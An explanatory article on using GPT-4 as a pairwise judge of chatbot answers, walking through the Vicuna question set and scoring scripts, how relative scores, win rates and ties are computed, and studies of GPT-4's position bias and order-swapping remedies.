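# GPT-4 as a pairwise judge of chatbot answers: the Vicuna evaluation protocol, repeated scoring and known biases

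## What a GPT-4 pairwise judge is and why it came into use

A GPT-4 pairwise judge compares two chatbots' answers in place of human raters. An evaluator gives both chatbots the same question, puts the question and both answers into a prompt, and asks GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, which answer is better or how many points each deserves. The evaluator repeats this for dozens of questions and adds up the results. Researchers call the general practice of using a large language model (LLM) to evaluate answers "LLM-as-a-judge". Evaluators have since moved on to newer judges, but the method spread with GPT-4, and the early studies of its faults largely examined GPT-4.

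The need for such a judge grew out of instruction tuning. A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text, and with only this training it tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, which teaches it to reply to requests, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions, trained a large model on them, and found that it became much better even at kinds of task that were absent from the training.

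Many of those tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, have an answer that a program can check, but most requests to chatbots do not. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending to its models. About 46% asked for a piece of writing and another 11% for ideas, while classification and questions about a supplied text together made up about 6%. Their examples include a request for ways to regain enthusiasm for a career and one for a story about a bear who visits the beach and befriends a seal. Countless stories would satisfy the second request, so an evaluator learns very little from a program that compares a chatbot's story with a stored one.

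### What evaluators used before

One option was to avoid open-ended questions and use a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects and is quick to mark without dispute. But a model can do well on MMLU and still be a poor assistant. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. LLaMA-13B, a Meta model without instruction tuning, and Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built on it, both answered correctly that the money supply increases. When asked next for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated phrases about the money supply three times over, while Vicuna wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs.

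A starker case in the same paper compares LLaMA-13B with a small Vicuna model tuned on only about 3,000 conversations. LLaMA scored higher on MMLU, with 47.0 to Vicuna's 37.3, but on open-ended questions it got 2.61 points out of ten and Vicuna got 5.95. GPT-4 awarded those points, so using them to argue for GPT-4 as a judge is a little circular. But Ouyang and colleagues had already found much the same thing with human raters. They compared several models with a baseline that had learned from human-written answers. Models tuned on collections of academic datasets won fewer than 30% of the comparisons, while OpenAI's InstructGPT, tuned on human preferences, won 73%.

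Another option was to keep the open-ended question and measure how many words the answer shares with a reference text. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts shared words and short runs of words. ROUGE is a similar measure for summaries. Both assume that a good answer looks like the reference, but in conversation it often doesn't. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of someone who suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active. A model's reply, which accepts and mentions a new film about Turing, is sensible but has a BLEU score of 0.

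Liu and colleagues then checked how well such measures follow human ratings, using correlation, where 1 means that two sets of scores rank the answers identically and 0 means that they are unrelated. The best measure on Twitter conversations, a version of BLEU, reached 0.36, but it reached only 0.04 on technical support chats. When they split the human raters into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.95, so the raters were judging something consistently that BLEU mostly missed. Removing punctuation and very common words from the Twitter replies cut the 0.36 to 0.20, which suggests that a good part of that correlation came from commas and words like "the". Later measures used small language models to compare meanings instead of words, but Li, Jiang and colleagues report in their 2024 survey, *From Generation to Judgment*, that these still capture qualities such as helpfulness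 poorly.

The remaining option was to ask people. This is the obvious method, since chatbot evaluations are usually meant to measure human preference, and the main objection is the time and money it takes. In *TuringAdvice* (2020), three crowdworkers rated each piece of machine-written advice on 200 situations from Reddit, at $1.86 per piece, or roughly $400 for each model. A team can afford that once, but less easily for every new version of its model.

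Human ratings are also less reliable than the phrase "gold standard" suggests. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers whether a person or a machine had written a text. With texts from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, the workers were right 49.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They explained their choices by form (spelling, style, tone) about twice as often as by content, and different workers cited the same feature as evidence for opposite conclusions. Picking the better of two answers is a different task, so the result does not carry over directly, but it does show what hurried readers look at. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, notes that ratings vary greatly, both between raters and within the same rater, although averages over many ratings can still be useful.

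### The Vicuna release

In March 2023 a group of students and faculty from Berkeley and four other universities released Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA tuned on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. According to the release post, LMSYS's *Vicuna*, the training cost around $300, which is less than it would have cost to have people rate the model at the *TuringAdvice* price.

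The group also wanted a new test because the questions that came with Alpaca, an earlier chatbot from Stanford, had become so easy for good chatbots that people struggled to tell their answers apart. Published questions can also leak into training data. The group chose eight categories, including roleplay, coding and maths, and Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up). GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the group kept ten per category, for a total of 80, known as the *Vicuna question set*. Five chatbots answered them: LLaMA, Alpaca, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Vicuna. GPT-4 then rated the answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, comparing Vicuna with each of the other four.

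The headline was that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In a note marked by an asterisk, the Vicuna group called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4" and asked for more rigorous work. They also warned in the post that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and maths answers. These caveats were unusually frank for a product launch, and it would be unfair to say the group oversold the method. Other researchers still adopted it quickly.

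Zheng and colleagues, who include much of the Vicuna team, argue that models like GPT-4 are trained on human preferences, so their judgments should resemble people's. They add that such a judge can evaluate thousands of answers without human effort and that it writes an explanation with each score, which a person can read and dispute. In their own tests, GPT-4 agreed with human votes in more than 80% of cases, excluding ties.

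### Three ways to use a judge

Zheng and colleagues distinguish three designs. In *pairwise comparison* the judge sees one question with two answers. The Vicuna version uses a *two-score prompt*, in which the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. The later version uses a *verdict prompt*, in which the judge names the better answer or declares a tie. In *single-answer grading* the judge sees one answer and scores it alone. In *reference-guided grading*, which can be combined with either of the other designs, the prompt also contains a solution to check against. This helps most where a right answer exists, as in maths. Zheng and colleagues had the judge produce that solution itself before it saw the chatbots' attempts. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) covers a stricter form of the task, in which the judge marks one student's solution against a reference answer and a rubric, and must notice missing steps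 and give partial credit.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as models are added. With n models there are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so 5 models make 10 pairs and 28 models make 378. Over 80 questions, 28 models would need 30,240 comparisons, while grading each answer separately would take 2,240 gradings. The Vicuna group compared the other four models only with Vicuna, which reduced ten pairs to four but left out direct comparisons such as ChatGPT against Bard. The group acknowledged that its GPT-4 pipeline offered no scalable way to add new models to a ranking in its launch post for Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots.

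A judge that grades each answer separately may give two answers an 8 even though one is slightly better. It is more likely to detect the difference when it sees them together. Separate scores may also shift when the judge changes. If OpenAI updates GPT-4 and the new version marks everything one point lower, a chatbot tested after the update will look worse than an equally good one tested before it. Scoring both answers in the same prompt would avoid this, because both would lose the point and the gap between them would not change.

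This made pairwise comparison look like the more careful choice in 2023, but newer evidence is less favorable. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested judges on answers with added features that appeal to a judge but have no bearing on quality. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, and absolute scores in only 9%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored two sets of answers one answer at a time. The scores for the two sets differed on average by less than 0.4 points out of ten, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. When the same models had to choose between answers, they still picked winners, and their choices were unstable on many questions where the scores were almost equal. Neither result concerns the original GPT-4, but a judge that is sensitive to small differences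 can plausibly be sensitive to irrelevant ones too.

### From the Vicuna questions to MT-Bench

In June 2023 the group published a replacement for its own test. *MT-Bench* has 80 questions in eight categories, like the old set, but people wrote them, and each has a second turn that builds on the first. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) gives MT-Bench scores for 28 models, which the group produced with single-answer grading instead of the pairwise judging it had made popular.

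LMSYS also retired the old test. On the code-sharing site GitHub, it lists vicuna-blog-eval, the repository with the Vicuna questions and scripts, as a public archive. The repository's front page, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, describes it as deprecated and directs readers to the MT-Bench code. LMSYS explains there that the questions are "relatively easy" and that the pipeline does not address weaknesses of GPT-4 judging such as *position bias*, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The group created this archive on 29 June 2023, three months after the Vicuna release.

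### Four statistical terms

Readers of a judge's scores need a way to tell whether one chatbot's lead is real or due to chance. Suppose a judge scores chatbots A and B on five questions, and A's score minus B's is 2, 0, 1, −1 and 3. The *mean*, or average, of these differences is 1 point in A's favour.

The *standard deviation* measures how widely the individual questions scatter around that mean. The squared distances from the mean are 1, 1, 0, 4 and 4, which add up to 10. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of questions, and taking the square root gives about 1.6 points.

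The *standard error* measures how much the mean would vary if the evaluator repeated the test with new questions. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, so here it is 1.6/√5, or about 0.7. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) shows that one sample is enough to estimate this variation, using blood sugar readings from 36 people. The formula gives a standard error of 5, and the means of 10,000 simulated repeats of the study had a standard deviation of 5.01.

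The *95% interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the mean to 1.96 above it, here from about −0.4 to 2.4. If the evaluator repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true mean. This interval includes zero, so A's lead may be due to chance in which questions were asked. Five questions are too few for the 1.96 rule, and a proper interval would be wider. With the same mean and standard deviation over 80 questions, the interval would shrink to between 0.65 and 1.35, and chance would be a poor explanation for A's lead.

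The example first subtracts B's score from A's on each question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because the same questions tend to be hard for both models, and subtracting removes that shared difficulty. Miller defines the "true mean" as the average over a hypothetical, endless supply of questions from which the evaluator drew the test questions at random. The Vicuna questions were not a random sample, because GPT-4 wrote them and the group picked the ones it liked best. The interval also allows only for chance. If the judge gives A an extra half point on every question because A's answers are longer, the mean moves by half a point and the interval's width does not change.

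## Getting scores for one pair of answers and adding them up

The Vicuna group released its evaluation scripts along with its results, so anyone can follow a judgement from the question to the final total. The developer of ChatVID, a chatbot that discusses videos, copied the evaluation folder into a project on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and code. The copy contains the 80 questions, the prompts for GPT-4, and a file of GPT-4's reviews comparing LLaMA's answers with Alpaca's, a pairing that the group left out of its release post.

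### One judgement, step by step

The first question in the set is "How can I improve my time management skills?" The evaluator first collects one answer from each chatbot. One script sends the question to ChatGPT over the internet, and another runs models such as LLaMA and Alpaca on the evaluator's own hardware. Bard had no public API at the time, so the group's instructions suggest entering its answers by hand.

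Each chatbot answers only once, and its answer depends partly on chance. The script runs the local models at a *temperature* of 0.7, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. A second run would probably give different answers. When the group asked LLaMA for an email announcing a new product, it returned a blank answer, which GPT-4 then judged, though LLaMA might well have written something on another try.

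LLaMA answered the question on time management with a list of 16 strategies, and Alpaca with a short paragraph about priorities, breaks and to-do lists. The evaluator's script puts the question and both answers into a template, followed by the instructions. It marks where each answer starts and ends, and labels the writers "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" so that GPT-4 does not see the chatbots' names. GPT-4 returned "9 8" on the first line, then explained in a paragraph that both answers were accurate but LLaMA's was more detailed and better structured. The script reads the two numbers from the first line and saves them with the explanation. It waits ten seconds after each request to stay within OpenAI's usage limits, so a full comparison takes about 13 minutes.

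GPT-4's explanations can expose a bad score. For a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript, GPT-4 gave LLaMA's answer a 3 and Alpaca's an 8, and called Alpaca's answer accurate. Alpaca had written that Python is compiled and JavaScript interpreted, and that Python typically runs faster. Programmers normally call Python interpreted, and JavaScript is usually faster. LLaMA's answer was repetitive and contradicted itself, so Alpaca probably deserved to win, but an 8 seems too high.

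### The instructions to the judge

The script sends a *system message* before the template to give GPT-4 the role of "a helpful and precise assistant for checking the quality of the answer".

With the general prompt, which covers 70 of the 80 questions, GPT-4 gives each answer one overall score instead of separate scores for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The prompt leaves it to GPT-4 how much a factual mistake should lower that score compared with a missing detail. Naming "level of detail" as a criterion may also raise the scores of longer answers.

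The group asked for the scores first, alone on one line, with the explanation after them. This makes the scores easy for a program to find, but GPT-4 writes its reply from beginning to end, so it picks the scores before it has written any reasoning. It can then only use the explanation to justify scores it has already chosen, and later evaluators measured a benefit from having the judge explain first. In the last sentence of the prompt, the group also asked GPT-4 to avoid bias and not let the order of the answers affect its judgement, but GPT-4 still showed position bias.

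The group wrote a separate prompt for the seven questions that ask for code. GPT-4 has to check whether the code solves the problem, runs efficiently, has clear comments and follows good practice. The prompt defines a score of 1 as nonsense or no code, and 10 as perfect. GPT-4 did not keep to this definition when it scored answers to a question asking for an implementation of binary search. LLaMA replied only that it would implement one, and got 2. Alpaca described the algorithm in words and got 7, even though GPT-4 noted that it had supplied no code.

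The remaining three questions are maths problems. For these, GPT-4 has to solve the problem itself, then check each chatbot's work step by step before giving its scores. In one problem, the chatbots had to find the length of a line between two points. GPT-4 calculated 10 units and gave 10 points to LLaMA, which had the right answer, and 1 to Alpaca, which had answered 8.

### Settings and unreadable scores

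The script looks for the scores on the first line of a review, but with the maths prompt, GPT-4 first says that it will solve the problem and gives the scores at the end. When the script doesn't find exactly two numbers, it saves −1 for each answer and prints a message telling the evaluator to fix the pair by hand. The group seems to have done this, since its saved maths scores are whole numbers, such as 10 and 1, while the script adds a decimal point to every score it reads, such as 9.0.

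An evaluator who overlooks the message will get wrong totals. On the three maths questions, GPT-4 gave LLaMA 1, 2 and 10 points and gave Alpaca 1 point each time. If the −1s stay in the file in place of these scores, LLaMA's total will be 16 points too low and Alpaca's 6 points too low.

Small differences in format can cause the same failure. The script accepts "8 9" and "8,9" but rejects "8, 9", because it turns the comma into a second space and then finds an empty item between the two spaces. It also doesn't check that scores lie between 1 and 10, so it accepted the 0 that GPT-4 gave LLaMA's blank email. It accepts fractional scores too, such as the 8.5 that GPT-4 gave one of Alpaca's film reviews. In its instructions, the group tells users to double-check the scores that the script extracts.

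GPT-4 runs at a temperature of 0.2, which is low but not zero, so it can give different scores when the same prompt is repeated. The programmers left a comment beside this value as a reminder to find out which temperature is best for evaluation. The script also requests "gpt-4" without naming a *snapshot*, a dated version that OpenAI keeps fixed, so an evaluator who reruns it months later may unknowingly use a different judge.

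Other teams copied these choices along with the code. The version for LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about images, is on Hugging Face and has the same system message, temperature and reminder to find a better temperature. It lets evaluators write a prompt for each category of question and uses a default for the rest. It also keeps the fragile method of reading scores from the first line. If this fails, the script prints an error with the review and saves −1 for both scores, without the original message about fixing scores by hand.

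### Adding up 80 pairs

After the last question, the evaluator adds up each chatbot's points. LMSYS published these totals for Vicuna and its four opponents. The last column shows Vicuna's *relative score*, its total divided by the opponent's total over the same questions.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
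| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The headline claim that Vicuna has about 90% of ChatGPT's quality comes from the bottom row, where Vicuna's total of 638 is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. ChatGPT averaged about 8.7 points per question and Vicuna about 8.0.

A relative score of 92% may be further from equal than it sounds. Inverting the ratios in the other rows gives Alpaca 83% of Vicuna's points and LLaMA 74%, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to each of them on more than 90% of the questions. Since a chatbot can lose almost every comparison and still collect about three quarters of its opponent's points, most of the differences that matter here fall between about 70% and 100%.

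One reason is that GPT-4 tends to avoid the bottom of the scale. When the group asked LLaMA for a travel blog post, LLaMA wrote one line introducing the post and stopped. GPT-4 called this unhelpful and gave it 4 points, against 8 for Alpaca. LLaMA's relative score on that question is therefore 50%, even though its answer had no content.

The percentage also depends on how strict the judge is. If a harsher judge took four points off every answer, each chatbot would lose 320 points over the 80 questions, leaving Vicuna with 318 and ChatGPT with 373. The gap would still be 55 points, but the relative score would fall from 92% to 85%. Dividing one total by another only makes sense if zero points means zero quality, and the general prompt does not define what any score on the scale means.

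LMSYS also reported that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as better than or equal to ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, or 36 of the 80, so ChatGPT won the other 44. "92% of ChatGPT's score" and "behind ChatGPT on most questions" are both correct descriptions of the result, but they give different impressions. In the opening paragraph of the release post, LMSYS claims that Vicuna reaches more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Bard, and that it beats LLaMA and Alpaca in more than 90% of cases. These percentages are not comparable, because the first is a ratio of points and the second is a share of questions.

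### Why Vicuna has four different totals

Vicuna's total ranges from 638 against ChatGPT to 704 against Alpaca, a difference of 66 points. The script that builds the group's results page loads the same file of Vicuna answers for all four comparisons, so only the other answer in the prompt changed. The 66-point difference is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 scores each answer relative to the other, so an answer that gets a 9 beside a weak one may get an 8 beside a strong one. This would explain why Vicuna scored lower against ChatGPT and Bard than against LLaMA and Alpaca. It would not explain why Vicuna scored ten points higher against Alpaca than against LLaMA, since Alpaca was the stronger opponent. Some of the variation may be judge noise, which is the difference between scores that a judge gives to an identical prompt.

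The scores are not absolute, so a chatbot's total can be compared only with its opponent's total from the same set of prompts. The totals can't place Vicuna in a ranking, because its 704 points would put it above ChatGPT's 693, while its 638 would put it below Bard's 664. The same problem arises when someone tests a new chatbot against ChatGPT and compares its total with one from an older test against a different opponent.

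The order of the answers may also matter here. The script judges each pair in only one order. The names of the group's results files list the other chatbot first and Vicuna second, which suggests that Vicuna was always Assistant 2.

### When points and wins disagree

The *win rate* is the share of questions on which the judge prefers a chatbot's answer. The chatbot with the higher total score usually has the higher win rate too, but not always. Suppose chatbots A and B answer ten questions. On nine of them, A scores 8 and B scores 8.5. On the tenth, A scores 10 and B scores 1. A's total is 9 × 8 + 10 = 82, and B's is 9 × 8.5 + 1 = 77.5, so A has a relative score of 106% but a win rate of 10%.

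The example is extreme, but GPT-4 did give nine-point margins: LLaMA and Alpaca scored 10 and 1 on the question about the length of the line, and 0 and 9 on the product email. Many of its other margins are a single point, so one wrong number or blank answer can cancel one-point wins on nine other questions.

The real scores below show a milder version of this. GPT-4 gave them to LLaMA and Alpaca on the first ten Vicuna questions, which make up the "generic" category.

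| Question | LLaMA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Time management | 9 | 8 |
| Dealing with stress | 9 | 7 |
| Python and JavaScript | 3 | 8 |
| Productivity at home | 8 | 9 |
| Quantum computing | 8 | 9 |
| Protein sources | 8 | 9 |
| Critical thinking | 8 | 6 |
| Challenges in education | 7 | 9 |
| Consumer behaviour | 9 | 7 |
| Conflict at work | 7 | 9 |
| **Total** | **76** | **81** |

LLaMA has a relative score of 94% and a win rate of 40%, not far from Vicuna's figures against ChatGPT. The entire five-point gap between LLaMA and Alpaca comes from the question about Python and JavaScript. Without that question, both chatbots have 73 points, but the win rate barely changes because Alpaca still wins five of the other nine. GPT-4 overlooked Alpaca's mistakes on the Python and JavaScript question, so the score with the most influence on the total is also one of the more doubtful ones.

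The win rate can understate a serious failure, so it isn't simply better than the relative score. If B's single 1 was for dangerous medical advice, an evaluator should care about it more than about nine differences of half a point. The relative score reflects such a failure, but it doesn't show whether a gap comes from one very bad answer or many slightly worse ones. An evaluator can find out in a few minutes by listing the largest margins and reading those answers.

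### Scores or a verdict

If the prompt asks for a verdict instead of scores, the evaluator can count only wins, losses and ties, so an answer that would have won 10 to 1 counts the same as one that would have won 8.5 to 8.

Some early users of the two-score prompt came to prefer verdicts to scores because nobody had defined what an 8 means. The Vicuna set includes requests for a pirate captain's speech to the crew and an estimate of how many atoms are in a grain of salt. There is no reason to think an 8 means the same quality on both, but the evaluator adds the scores as if it did. GPT-4's scores for LLaMA and Alpaca support the complaint. LLaMA got an 8 for a sound answer on quantum computing, and another 8 for offering only general tips, such as using a proper greeting, when asked for help writing a business email. Defining the scale might help, but GPT-4 gave a 7 to an answer without code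 even though the prompt reserved a score of 1 for such answers.

A verdict avoids this problem, because GPT-4 only has to decide which of two answers to the same question is better. But a verdict doesn't show how much better it is. LLaMA's blank email would count as one defeat, and so would its resignation letter, which scored 9 to Alpaca's 10.

The two kinds of prompt also produce ties differently. Under the two-score prompt, a tie occurs when GPT-4 gives both answers the same score, so the number of ties depends on how finely it divides the scale. In the invented example with A and B, suppose that GPT-4 used only whole points and gave 8 where it would otherwise have given 8.5. A's nine narrow defeats would become ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate would rise from 10% to 55%, although the answers have not changed. Under a verdict prompt, GPT-4 declares a tie directly, but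 it still has to judge how close two answers must be to count as tied.

The evaluator then has to decide how to count ties. LMSYS counted them in Vicuna's favour in its 45% figure (36 of 80 questions), and did not report in its release post how many of the 36 were ties. If, for example, 16 were ties and 20 were wins, counting only the wins would give Vicuna 20 out of 80, or 25%. Leaving out the ties would give 20 out of 64, or 31%. Counting each tie as half a win would give 35%, and counting each as a full win would give 45%. All four figures come from the same judgements, so a win rate is hard to interpret without a stated rule for ties.

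An evaluator who has pairs of scores can turn them into wins, losses and ties without calling GPT-4 again, as the Vicuna group did for its 45%. Scores can't be recovered from verdicts, so the two-score file is worth keeping even when the evaluator plans to publish the win rate. But wins worked out from scores may differ from the verdicts GPT-4 would give if asked directly, especially where the scores are only half a point apart.

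## Judging each pair in both orders

The Vicuna group judged each pair in one order only, probably with Vicuna's answer second. GPT-4 tends to give more points to whichever answer comes first, so Vicuna's published score, 92% of ChatGPT's, may be a little too low.

An evaluator can check whether the order of two answers affects GPT-4's judgment by doing an *order swap*, which means sending GPT-4 the same question and answers again with the answers' positions exchanged. The swap needs only a second round of calls to GPT-4, with no new chatbot answers or human ratings.

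### How often a swap changes the result

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, ran the swap on the Vicuna question set and introduced the *conflict rate* to measure its effect. Take one of the two chatbots. For question i, let r(i) be its result (win, tie or loss) when its answer comes first, and s(i) its result when its answer comes second. Over N questions,

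conflict rate = (number of questions where r(i) ≠ s(i)) / N

*Consistency* is the share of results that stay the same when the two answers swap positions. A change from a win to a tie counts as a conflict, the same as a change from a win to a loss.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Changed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
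| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90% | 42 of 80 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 41 questions when its answer came first and on 19 when it came second. Depending on the order, an evaluator using the same answers and the same judge could have reported that Vicuna wins most of its comparisons with ChatGPT or fewer than a quarter of them.

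Vicuna's win counts in the two orders differ by 22, but 37 results changed. The other 15 changes did not affect the gap because they were switches between a tie and a loss or cancelled each other out. Against Alpaca, Vicuna's win rate was the same in both orders, although four results changed. Comparing win rates can therefore miss conflicts that a question-by-question check would find.

Conflicting verdicts can also come from random variation in the judge's output, which Wang and colleagues kept small by setting the temperature to 0. Such variation should favour each position about equally often, so it is a poor explanation for the first position's lead of 22 questions.

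### Tests on nearly identical answers

Zheng and colleagues built a harder test. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, then asked several judges to compare the two answers in both orders. Since the same model wrote both answers, they were often very similar, and sometimes even people could not tell which was better. The results for GPT-4 depended on the prompt:

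| Prompt | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict prompt | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| Verdict prompt, assistants renamed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |
| Verdict prompt, shortened | 62.5% | 35.0% | 2.5% |
| Two-score prompt | 51.2% | 46.2% | 2.5% |

The two-score version did worst. A judge that must give two scores may add half a point to the first answer when it would otherwise have declared a tie, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

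The shortened prompt leaves out the requests to avoid position bias and to give a brief explanation. Consistency fell by only 2.5 points, or two questions out of 80, so telling GPT-4 to be fair seems to achieve very little. Renaming the assistants also made almost no difference to GPT-4's consistency, but it raised that of Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, from 23.8% to 56.2%. Much of Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first position was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A".

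Findings about position bias carry over poorly from one set-up to another, as GPT-3.5's results show. When Wang and colleagues used it as a judge, it favoured the second answer, and its judgements conflicted between the two orders less often when they asked for a verdict (50.0%) than when they asked for two scores (82.5%). When Zheng and colleagues tested it, it favoured the first answer and was more consistent with scores (55.0%) than with verdicts (46.2%). The two studies used different answers and wording, and either difference could explain the results. An evaluator who changes the prompt should test both orders again.

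Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three worked examples of good judgements to the verdict prompt: one where A is better, one where B is better and one tie. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. The share of results favouring the first answer fell from 30.0% to 10.0%, but the share favouring the second rose from 5.0% to 12.5%, leaving a slight bias towards the second. The longer prompts cost four times as much, and GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same. Swapping the order is the better choice because it only doubles the cost and shows which results depend on the order.

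### Open questions and close contests

Position bias is much stronger on some kinds of question than on others. Zheng and colleagues give this breakdown for the eight MT-Bench categories:

| Category | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 36% | 60% | 4% |
| Writing | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| STEM | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Roleplay | 68% | 30% | 2% |
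| Reasoning | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Extraction | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Coding | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Maths | 86% | 4% | 10% |

The judge is most consistent on questions where an answer can be plainly right or wrong. It is least consistent on essays and explanations, the open-ended questions that evaluators wanted a GPT-4 judge for. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, because it can make the same mistake in both orders. Judges often misjudge maths answers.

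GPT-4's verdicts also depend less on the order of the answers when the chatbots differ more in quality. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, a near equal, 67.5% of its verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped. The figure was 73.8% for GPT-3.5 against Vicuna-13B and 98.8% against LLaMA-13B. Wang and colleagues likewise found in their comparisons that GPT-4's results often changed when the scores were within a point of each other, and were fairly stable when the gap was three points or more.

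This has held up with newer judges. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) describes tests in which language models compared texts written by people, for example to decide which of two texts students would find easier to understand. Human ratings served as the ground truth for how far apart the texts were, and most of the position bias appeared on pairs that were close together.

A low conflict rate may therefore only mean that the evaluator chose two chatbots of clearly different quality. The 5% that Wang and colleagues measured for Vicuna against Alpaca is very weak evidence of how GPT-4 would judge two chatbots of similar quality.

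### The effect on relative scores

The conflict rate counts only results that change, so it misses score changes that affect a relative score without changing the winner. In 2023, another group that used the two-score prompt compared about 20 chatbots with ChatGPT on the Vicuna questions and calculated each relative score separately for the two orders. Some of the results appear below. Guanaco, Alpaca and FLAN v2 are versions of LLaMA tuned on different data, and 13B and 65B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

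| Chatbot | Score relative to ChatGPT when second | Score relative to ChatGPT when first |
|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 65B | 96.7% | 101.9% |
| Alpaca 13B | 63.8% | 76.7% |
| FLAN v2 65B | 37.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4 | 119.4% | 110.1% |

Guanaco 65B scores slightly below or slightly above ChatGPT, depending on the order of the answers. The group recommended reporting the mean of the two scores, 99.3%, which has a 95% interval of about four points on either side. The Vicuna-13B figures in the same results are best ignored, because they match those of another chatbot, Open Assistant, in every column, which looks like a copying error.

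The weaker chatbots' scores changed much more between the two orders than Guanaco's did, so the size of the bonus for coming first must depend on the answers that GPT-4 is comparing. A fixed bonus of about 2.6% of ChatGPT's score would produce Guanaco's gap of 5 points between the two orders. The same bonus would change Alpaca 13B's score by only about 4 points, but the score actually changed by 13.

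GPT-4's own answers are the exception: they did better when shown second. An answer that already earns 9 or 10 points has little room to score higher, which could explain why GPT-4 gained nothing from going first, but not why ChatGPT also gained nothing from it when compared with GPT-4.

### Combining the two orders

After judging each pair in both orders, the evaluator has to combine the two results. Wang and colleagues average each answer's scores over both orders and give the win to the higher average. This averaging also brought GPT-4's judgments closer to human labels. For verdicts, Zheng and colleagues use a stricter rule, declaring a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders and a tie otherwise.

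*RICo* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on choosing training data, uses a milder rule. GPT-4 scores the two answers in each pair from 1 to 10, in both orders. A win in one order and a tie in the other count as a win, a loss and a tie count as a loss, and a win and a loss count as a tie.

These rules can give quite different win rates. Suppose chatbots A and B answer five questions and the judge returns the scores below, with A's score always written first.

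| Question | Scores with A first | Scores with B first | Average the scores | Win in both orders | Win plus tie is a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9–7 | 8–7 | A wins | A wins | A wins |
| 2 | 9–8 | 8–8 | A wins | Tie | A wins |
| 3 | 9–7 | 7–8 | A wins | Tie | Tie |
| 4 | 8–8 | 7–9 | B wins | Tie | B wins |
| 5 | 8–7 | 7–8 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| **A's win rate** | **80%** | **20%** | **60%** | **20%** | **40%** |

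The win rates in the last row count only outright wins. If each tie counts as half a win, the three rules give 70%, 60% and 60%. Much of the disagreement between the rules therefore comes from how they handle ties.

Averaging differs from the other two rules in how it treats question 3, where the judge scored A two points higher in one order and B one point higher in the other. Averaging counts the one-point difference between those margins as evidence for A, which is reasonable only if one point on the judge's scale is meaningful. The strict rule doesn't rely on that assumption, but it discards more information. In the comparison of Vicuna with ChatGPT, it could give Vicuna at most 19 wins out of 80, because Vicuna won only 19 questions when its answer came second.

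The strict rule also records a tie whether the judge rates the answers equal in both orders or gives conflicting verdicts. Publishing the conflict rate beside the win rate shows readers how many ties come from conflicting verdicts.

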